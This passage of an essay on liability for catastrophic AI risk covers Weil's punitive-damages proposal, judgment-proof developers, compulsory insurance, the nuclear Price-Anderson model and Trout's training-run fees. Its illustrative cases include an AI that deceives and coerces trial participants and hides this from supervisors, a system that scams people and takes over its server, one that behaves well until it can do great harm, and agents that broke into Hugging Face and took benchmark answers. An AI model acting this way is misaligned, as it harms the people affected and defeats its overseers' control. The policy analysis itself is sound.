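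Under this method, it doesn't matter who receives the benefits, and the reasoning would be the same if all $81 billion went to shareholders. Weil uses such calculations to work out what a developer should pay for the risk, which at least makes the developer bear some of the cost. If the same calculations were used to decide whether the risk is permissible, one group of people could endanger everyone else for its own profit, as long as the profit were large enough.

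The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of human extinction were 1 in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the expected harm would be $801 billion. Two careful experts could easily disagree about that chance by more than a factor of ten. An insurer can check its estimates for car crashes against last year's accidents, but there will never be a record of past human extinctions to check against.

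### Why may anyone drive?

Anyone who wants to forbid risks of uncompensable harm has to explain why people may drive to work, since every trip carries some chance of killing a stranger, whom no payment could compensate.

The low probability of killing someone on a given trip only partly explains why we allow the trip. Nozick observes that trains may put a passer-by in as much danger as compulsory Russian roulette would, if the gun had enough chambers. We allow trains and prohibit the game because trains are useful.

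Consent doesn't explain much either. Many pedestrians never agreed to share the roads with cars, and babies couldn't have. Nozick thinks people may sometimes act without prior consent when getting it would be impossible or very expensive, provided they compensate those affected afterwards. A developer could say that it can't ask eight billion people for permission. But compensation is supposed to make up for the missing consent, and no one could be compensated after an extinction.

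Shared benefit is a more promising justification. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each would gain the freedom to pursue their own aims. Someone who never drives still eats food that came by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. Nozick objects that a child killed on the road has benefited little from this arrangement. That is true and troubling, but the benefits of driving are still shared more widely than those of a quarry that sells its stone elsewhere.

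AI developers could argue that their work resembles driving because almost everyone will eventually use AI or benefit from it. This argument may justify small risks of separate deaths, such as an agent's mistake that kills a patient, especially if the developer compensates her family. The argument is less convincing for a risk to everyone, because the harm would be much larger.

Suppose one technology kills 8,000 people a year in separate accidents, while another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion. The expected number of deaths per year is the same. But after the accidents, relatives can sue, engineers can find the fault, and voters can demand stricter rules. If the technology turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, people can stop using it. Nobody can do any of this after an extinction, and a catastrophe that destroyed courts and governments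 would make most of it very difficult. Scale therefore matters partly because people can correct their mistakes only if enough people and institutions survive.

### The patients who can't wait

Refusing to take a risk can also lead to deaths. Suppose a frontier model would find treatments that save 100,000 people a year, and waiting a year would halve the risk of the model causing human extinction. During that year, 100,000 people would die whom the treatments would have saved. If waiting cuts the risk from two in a million to one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If it cuts the risk from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, it saves eight million on average. Whether the delay is justified therefore depends on how dangerous the model is.

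Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm should come before providing benefits. This priority doesn't clearly favor waiting, because a cure for a fatal illness is more than an ordinary benefit. If death is especially bad because it ends a person's ability to do anything, death from cancer is just as bad.

The developer could still say that the two kinds of death differ morally, since it would cause the extinction but did not cause the cancer. Most people agree that killing is worse than failing to save, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. But we let ambulances endanger pedestrians to save patients, because the pedestrians' risk is small, the patient's need is great, and any pedestrian might be the next patient.

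Frick's way of assessing risks makes the patient's argument especially strong. Someone with an even chance of dying of cancer this year has far more to lose from a delay than a healthy person has from a one-in-a-million risk. This is probably the best moral argument for accepting some risk of harm that nobody could compensate. But it supports a dangerous model only if no safer one would find the treatment in time, and it weakens as the risk to everyone else grows. It also doesn't justify risks that a developer takes to release a shopping assistant before its rivals do.

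### People who may never exist

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Whether this adds to the wrong is a separate question from whether killing everyone alive today would be wrong. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: people would not be born, civilisation and rational life would end, existing people would suffer or die, and there would be psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two.

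According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020), Scanlon, Finneron-Burns and Frick all hold that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence, which would mean that someone who never exists has no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree. But even if Scanlon and the others are right, an AI accident that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people, who can object before it happens even though none of them could sue afterwards.

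People who will be born whatever happens have a different kind of claim. Suppose an AI catastrophe in 2030 ruins a country's hospitals, and a child born there in 2040 dies of a treatable infection. She couldn't object in 2030, but she has lost something. A developer might invoke what philosophers call the non-identity problem and reply that the catastrophe changed which couples met and when they had children, so this child would not have existed without it.

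Contractualists have a reasonable answer, which Endörfer explains is to consider the reasons anyone in a certain position would have rather than the wishes of actual individuals. We can know that anyone born in 2040 will have reason to want a working hospital without knowing who they will be. This answer covers people who will exist but not those who never will, because nobody would be in their position.

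Someone who adds up expected benefits can count future people, but must then decide how much their lives matter. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if we are confident that human survival is good, the weight we put on preventing extinction may depend on how good it is. Suppose 800 billion more people would live if humanity survived, and we count their lives as fully as our own. The year's delay that causes 100,000 patients to die is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8 million. If we count only people alive today, it has to lower the chance by more than 1 in 80,000.

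## Can developers be made to answer in advance for harm they could never pay for?

A company can lose only what it owns. If an accident would do more damage than the company could pay for, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give it enough reason to prevent the accident. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A frontier developer might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and still be judgment-proof against an accident that killed a million people. Several lawyers and policy researchers have looked for ways to make developers pay for such risks before the worst happens, through damages for smaller accidents, insurance premiums or fees to the government.

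### Nothing more to lose

Shavell's 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* explains that someone who can't pay for all the harm he might cause takes too little care and engages in too much dangerous activity. He also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of each premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. Companies can make the problem worse by moving their riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

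Ramakrishnan regards developers' inability to pay for such harm as a reason to prefer negligence. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, a disaster would cost the developer everything it has in either case, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might keep its assets after a disaster if it had chosen the safer release and a jury found that it had been careful.

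He also gives an example with three safety regimes. The disaster would do $200 billion of damage, and the developer has $5 billion. The last three columns show the developer's safety spending plus its expected loss, which is $5 billion multiplied by the chance of losing it.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, if the jury demands the comprehensive regime | Negligence, if the jury accepts the advanced regime |
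|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m |

A strictly liable developer would choose the basic regime. The comprehensive regime would be much better for everybody else, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. A jury following Judge Hand's formula would therefore require it, but a developer expecting such a jury would still choose the basic regime and risk losing the case. In this example, negligence leads to more care only if the jury settles for the advanced regime, which is less than it should require. The comprehensive regime would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability.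 So Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can work better, but the advantage may be small if the developer is far too poor to pay for the harm.

Ramakrishnan also thinks a company's lawyers have more influence under a negligence rule, because they can tell the chief executive that thorough testing might save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability, no amount of testing would save it, so he expects the decisions to be made by businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about the risk.

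### Charging for what nearly happened

To charge developers for disasters that haven't happened, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making them strictly liable for training and deploying advanced AI and requiring them to buy liability insurance. The amount of insurance would increase with the dangerous capabilities of their models. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary for an online forum, a developer would need coverage for the capabilities it expects before it trains a model, and for those it has measured before it deploys one.

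The proposal's most unusual part is its use of punitive damages. Suppose an AI system hurts a few people in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse. Nobody could have collected full damages for the worse outcome, so Weil would have the court add the expected cost of that outcome to the award for the harm that did occur.

In a 2024 reply to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which, split among the participants, would give each a further $20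 million.

Weil would make the developer pay the full $2 billion only if preventing the deception would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If the two had little to do with each other, he would reduce the punitive damages. He wants developers to have a reason to fix the fault that could lead to a catastrophe, and a developer gains nothing from fixing it if it can avoid the smaller harm more cheaply.

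Hurd thought it absurd that Fletcher's theory seemed to require payment for risk as well as injury, but Weil's proposal does roughly that. The proposal only partly serves Fletcher's idea of equal security, because the participants would receive $20 million each, mostly for a danger to other people, who would get nothing. Weil suggests sending some of the money to an AI safety fund, which would at least benefit more of the people at risk. Who receives the money doesn't matter to the incentive argument, as long as the developer pays it.

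### Eighty-one billion dollars

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that might kill a million people or wipe out humanity, with an expected harm of $81 billion. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The expected punitive damages across all the survivable cases would therefore have to total $81 billion.

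If the system were likely to produce 100 survivable cases, each would carry $810 million in punitive damages, which a large developer could pay. If there were only a 10 per cent chance of a single case, the award would have to be $810 billion, which no developer could pay. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion would expect to lose 10 per cent of that, or $5 billion, for taking a risk that costs other people $81 billion.

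Even with 100 cases, this developer could pay only the first 61 awards. It would also probably withdraw or repair the model after the first few, so a court would have to estimate how many cases were likely before then. The clinical trial raises the same difficulty. An award of $2 billion is right if the deployment was sure to produce one survivable case, but if the chance was one in ten, the award should be $20 billion.

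The threat of liability doesn't have to match the harm exactly to be useful. A developer that expected to lose $5 billion would have good reason to spend more on safety, even if the harm it risked were much greater.

### What would the jury know?

The $81 billion figure depends on disputed probabilities. Weil replies that a regulator has the same problem, since nobody can decide how strict a safety rule should be without some idea of the danger. A jury would also know more than a regulator, because it would decide after the system had failed and could consider how it failed. It would have to judge only what risk the developer should have seen in that system at deployment, not how likely AI in general is to kill everyone.

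Weil also thinks juries can make large mistakes without doing much damage, as long as the mistakes don't lean in one direction. Insolvency makes this less reassuring. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $5 billion would pay only $3 billion on average, because it can't pay all of the larger award. Less predictable juries will more often make awards that nobody can collect in full.

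Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would make developers much more careful. Smaller harms related to the catastrophe might be hard to find, and a company that received an enormous bill might not know what it should have done differently. Hiring better lawyers could look like a safer investment than making better models. This is a reasonable worry about the first few cases, when nobody would know how courts would calculate the damages, but developers would have more guidance after later ones.

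### If no warning comes

Weil admits that the proposal works badly if survivable cases are unlikely. In principle, none of these cases has to happen, because a developer that expects to pay for them will try to prevent them. But the developer must think they could happen. Weil gives the example of a system that scams people to collect resources and takes over the server it runs on before somebody shuts it down. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give its developer no reason to worry about such cases.

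The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are probably the closest thing so far to the warnings Weil has in mind. If Hugging Face sued under his rules, a jury would have to decide how likely running the agents that way was to lead to a far worse attack, such as one on a power grid. The jury could learn little about that from the benchmark answers the agents took, but it might learn more from the number of agents and how long OpenAI took to notice.

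A developer might also prevent only the small accidents. Suppose it could spend $10 million on a filter that stopped its model from lying to trial participants, or $100 million on research that also made a catastrophe less likely. If the filter prevented every lawsuit, the developer would avoid punitive damages while the larger danger remained. Weil recognises this problem, so he would reduce the award when preventing the smaller harm would do little about the larger one. That gives the developer less reason to prevent only the small accidents, but it also means the developer doesn't pay for the larger risk.

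### Punishing a careful company

American courts normally award punitive damages only against people who acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them even against a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. He relies on the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, who argue that punitive damages should make up for harm that goes uncompensated. If only one victim in four wins a lawsuit, ordinary damages cover a quarter of the harm, so in their view courts should multiply those damages by four whether or not the company behaved badly.

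Many lawyers think punitive damages should instead express society's condemnation, which a careful company may not deserve. Part of this objection is to the word "punitive", since a charge for endangering people need not condemn anyone, any more than an insurance premium does. But people bear outcome responsibility only for what they have caused, so it can't justify charging them for the risk of a catastrophe that never happened.

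Weil doesn't expect courts to change the rule on punitive damages, because they would find it hard to confine the change to AI. He thinks they could easily treat AI as abnormally dangerous without affecting other industries. The change to punitive damages would therefore have to come from legislatures, which have mostly passed laws that make it harder to sue. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends expanding punitive damages to address catastrophes that nobody could insure.

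A legislature would also have to change the law on damages for death. Courts rarely award anything for what a life was worth to the person who lost it, so under a literal reading of the law, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil thinks no court that accepted the rest of his argument would reach that result, but he would amend the statutes anyway.

### The Supreme Court's limits

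The United States Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has used this rule to limit punitive damages. In *BMW v Gore* (1996), a man learned that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and the Alabama courts allowed him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the punitive award grossly excessive. It considered how badly BMW had behaved, the 500 to 1 ratio of the award to his loss, and the much smaller penalties that statutes set for similar conduct.

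In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the participants would receive $900,000 each in punitive damages, or $90 million altogether, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion they would receive at 200 to 1.

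Weil points out that some precedents do support high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. The best one for him is probably *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages. It did so partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions, so harm that nearly happened can count towards a punitive award.

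But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and may consider that harm only in judging how badly the company behaved. The court added that the potential harm at issue in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. This is a serious problem for Weil, because nearly all the danger he wants to charge for is danger to other people. Each plaintiff's own share of the $81 billion is about $10.

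Weil thinks a statute might solve the constitutional problem by giving developers clear notice of what they could owe. That is a good answer to the court's concern about fair notice in *BMW v Gore*, but it doesn't fully answer *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money for everyone at risk. The charge would then be closer to a fine or a tax, and it isn't clear why it should depend on someone getting hurt first.

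### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson suggested something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that rapidly improves itself until it is very powerful. Hanson would apply strict liability because it is hard to judge how careful people should be with unfamiliar dangers, and he would also require insurance. He would base the developer's punitive damages on a checklist of ways AI might get out of control. Each item that applied to an accident would multiply the damages by a fixed number. If that number were three, four items would multiply the damages by 81 and five by 243.

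Hanson wanted a formula so that judges and juries would have less discretion. Weil doubts it would achieve this, since a jury would still have to decide whether a system that improved itself slightly was "self-improving". In the example, that decision could triple the damages. Weil also finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight, whereas his own is meant to measure the risk itself. But he admits that the quantities in his formula are very hard to estimate. If someone found a good approximation that juries could apply more easily, he would be happy for legislators to write it into a statute.

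In a reply also called *foom liability*, one reader says they first saw Hanson's plan as close to a ban on developing highly capable AI, but came to prefer it to a pause. They would have the most ambitious developers insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

### Somebody else's money

Compulsory insurance is the part of these proposals that best fits conditional permission, since a developer would have to show it could pay before going ahead. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might do and require cover for that amount. A developer that couldn't get that cover from an insurer, or the money from investors, couldn't deploy the model. A university that wanted to give its model away would have to meet the same condition.

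The developer in the earlier example had $500 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage, and it had no financial reason to buy a $1 million safeguard that would remove the risk. If it had to insure the $1.5 billion it could not pay itself, a premium that just covered the insurer's expected loss would be $1.5 million. Without the safeguard, the developer would expect to pay $2 million, including $500,000 from its own funds for damage. With the safeguard, the premium would fall to almost nothing, so the developer would pay little more than $1 million in total.

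This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard, so the insurer's inspections matter at least as much as its money. If the premium were $1.5 million either way, the safeguard would save the developer only $500,000, and the developer wouldn't buy it.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the developers who most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they move fastest. A premium would make them consider an insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurers also tend to charge more when a risk is uncertain, which would encourage developers to study it. Weil similarly expects insurers to be more cautious than developers.

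If no insurer would sell a policy, the requirement would effectively ban any developer that couldn't put up the money itself. Weil seems fairly comfortable with this. He says of laboratories that make viruses more dangerous that if their work isn't valuable enough to pay for the insurance, perhaps they shouldn't do it. Bramwell made the same argument about the traction engine, and it has the same weakness here, because some of the benefits may go to people who don't pay for them.

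The amount of insurance a developer carries would also affect its punitive damages. In his paper, Weil treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable, far more than the $10 billion or so that current policies cover. He would set the threshold for insurable harm low at first and let a developer raise it by buying more cover. If a developer could insure against $100 billion of harm, ordinary damages would apply to accidents up to that size, and only the risk of larger ones would count towards punitive damages.

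### What insurers sold in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) separates policies that expressly cover AI from those that exclude it. "Silent" policies, which don't mention AI, might or might not cover the harm it causes. Tran reports that major insurers were trying out policies for financial losses from chatbots that make things up. Such losses suit insurers because it is usually clear who lost money and how much.

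Other insurers gained a way to avoid the risk in January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. If a small firm's AI agent damaged a stranger's server, a policy with such a clause might not pay, and the stranger's compensation would then depend on whether the firm or the developer could pay.

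A catastrophe is much harder to insure than a chatbot's mistake. *The Insurability Frontier* reduces the usual tests of insurability to six, including whether losses are accidental, whether anyone can estimate them, whether the largest possible loss is limited, and whether customers can afford the premium. A risk of human extinction fails at least the tests of estimation and limited loss, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of $2 billion in damage passes both if the insurer believes the estimate.

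Companies were also trying to produce better estimates. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes how the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company develops safety standards, audits and risk models for insurers. Trout and his co-authors believe insurance can reward safer AI as it once rewarded safer buildings. They speak for a company with a commercial interest in this market, so their optimism is weaker evidence than an insurer's willingness to cover a frontier developer for billions of dollars.

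### The nuclear bargain

Insurers faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when nobody had much experience of reactor accidents. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

A nuclear operator now buys about $500 million of cover for each site. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to nuclear regulator figures reproduced in an online forum post, *Nuclear Liability*. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, or about $15 billion in total for 95 reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts this second layer at about $13 billion.

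The operators owe nothing above that amount. The statute commits Congress only to reviewing the accident and doing what it thinks necessary to compensate the public, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as the third layer. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the industry would pay about $15.5 billion, and Congress would decide how to split the remaining $84.5 billion between taxpayers and victims.

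The law also directs claims to the operator, so that victims don't have to work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. In the United States, the operator's insurance achieves this by also covering its suppliers. Victims can get compensation more easily, but some outcome responsibility is lost, because the company whose valve caused the accident may pay nothing. The second layer departs further from outcome responsibility by making operators pay for accidents at reactors they don't run.

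The benefit principle justifies that better, since all the operators profit from nuclear power and can spread the cost among their customers. A Lawfare article proposes something similar for frontier AI developers, who would share what its author calls residual liability. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, and an accident that bankrupted one developer might also ruin the others.

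The benefit principle does not support the cap, because shareholders keep their profits while other people bear the largest losses. Tran asks what could justify using public money to back a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies that a government that promises support in advance can ask for something in return, such as better security. It also reports that Price-Anderson has brought in slightly more money than it has cost. This surplus is weak evidence that the public got a good bargain, because no American accident has yet exhausted even the first layer of insurance.

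### Trout's case for a cap

Trout would adapt the nuclear model to AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. A legislature might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved critical infrastructure or weapons such as pathogens.

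Trout answers the objection that a cap on liability encourages carelessness by arguing that a company's liability already stops at what it owns. If a developer has $5 billion and the law requires insurance up to $50 billion, victims can collect ten times as much as before, even though the law now limits what the developer owes. He suspects that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care, and he wants to keep premiums affordable because AI could benefit many people who don't pay for it.

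He also expects insurers to improve safety. They normally hesitate to fund safety research that rivals can use for free, or to make demands that might drive customers away. But the risks from AI are so large that insurers would probably have to pool their money, and developers couldn't refuse to buy insurance. The American nuclear industry has such a pool, whose engineers inspect reactors. Reactor operators also set up their own safety institute, which once got a company's chief executive dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings he had ignored.

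This is Trout's best evidence, but it comes from an industry of similar reactors under a strict regulator. Weil thinks AI is decisively different because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the largest accidents, and he argues that the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Trout's reply about solvency is stronger than Weil allows, because removing the cap wouldn't let anyone collect money that the developer and its insurers don't have. But the reply works only if the cap is well above what the developer could otherwise pay, and even then it doesn't address harm above the cap.

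### A fee for each training run

For harm that nobody could insure, Trout proposes a separate government programme. Before each large training run, a developer would pay a fee based on the expected cost of the disasters that might result. In return, the government would take on the developer's liability for those disasters. For Weil's system, a fee covering the full risk would be $81 billion. The developer would owe the fee even if no survivable accident ever served as a warning, so the scheme avoids Weil's problem.

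Weil objects to taxes of this kind because nobody can measure how dangerous a system is before it runs. Carbon taxes work because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two models of the same size may pose very different risks. He adds that if a government could measure the danger in advance, it could simply decide whether to allow the system.

Trout would get the estimates by surveying experts, including the developers. Experts would earn a bonus for answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. Suppose they expect 10 per cent of their colleagues to put the chance of a certain disaster at 1 in 1,000, and 25 per cent do. Those who gave that answer would earn the bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, the government could ignore each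 developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

The method can reveal what experts privately believe, but not whether they are right, since an answer can be surprisingly common and still wrong. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. He criticises the old nuclear fees for depending only on a reactor's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. His own fee would have much the same fault unless it also depended on what each developer did to make its model safe.

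For a large but survivable disaster, the fees serve the benefit principle and could help the government compensate victims. For extinction, they work only as an incentive because, as Trout notes, the government would be judgment-proof too. If a developer may impose a risk only on condition that it repairs the harm, paying the fee can't meet that condition for extinction. Whether the developer should be allowed to take that risk at all, whatever the fee, is a separate question.

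Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. If one developer gave a project $4 million, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million. This would give developers a reason to support research that helped them all lower their fees, though they could exploit the formula by secretly agreeing to fund one another's projects.
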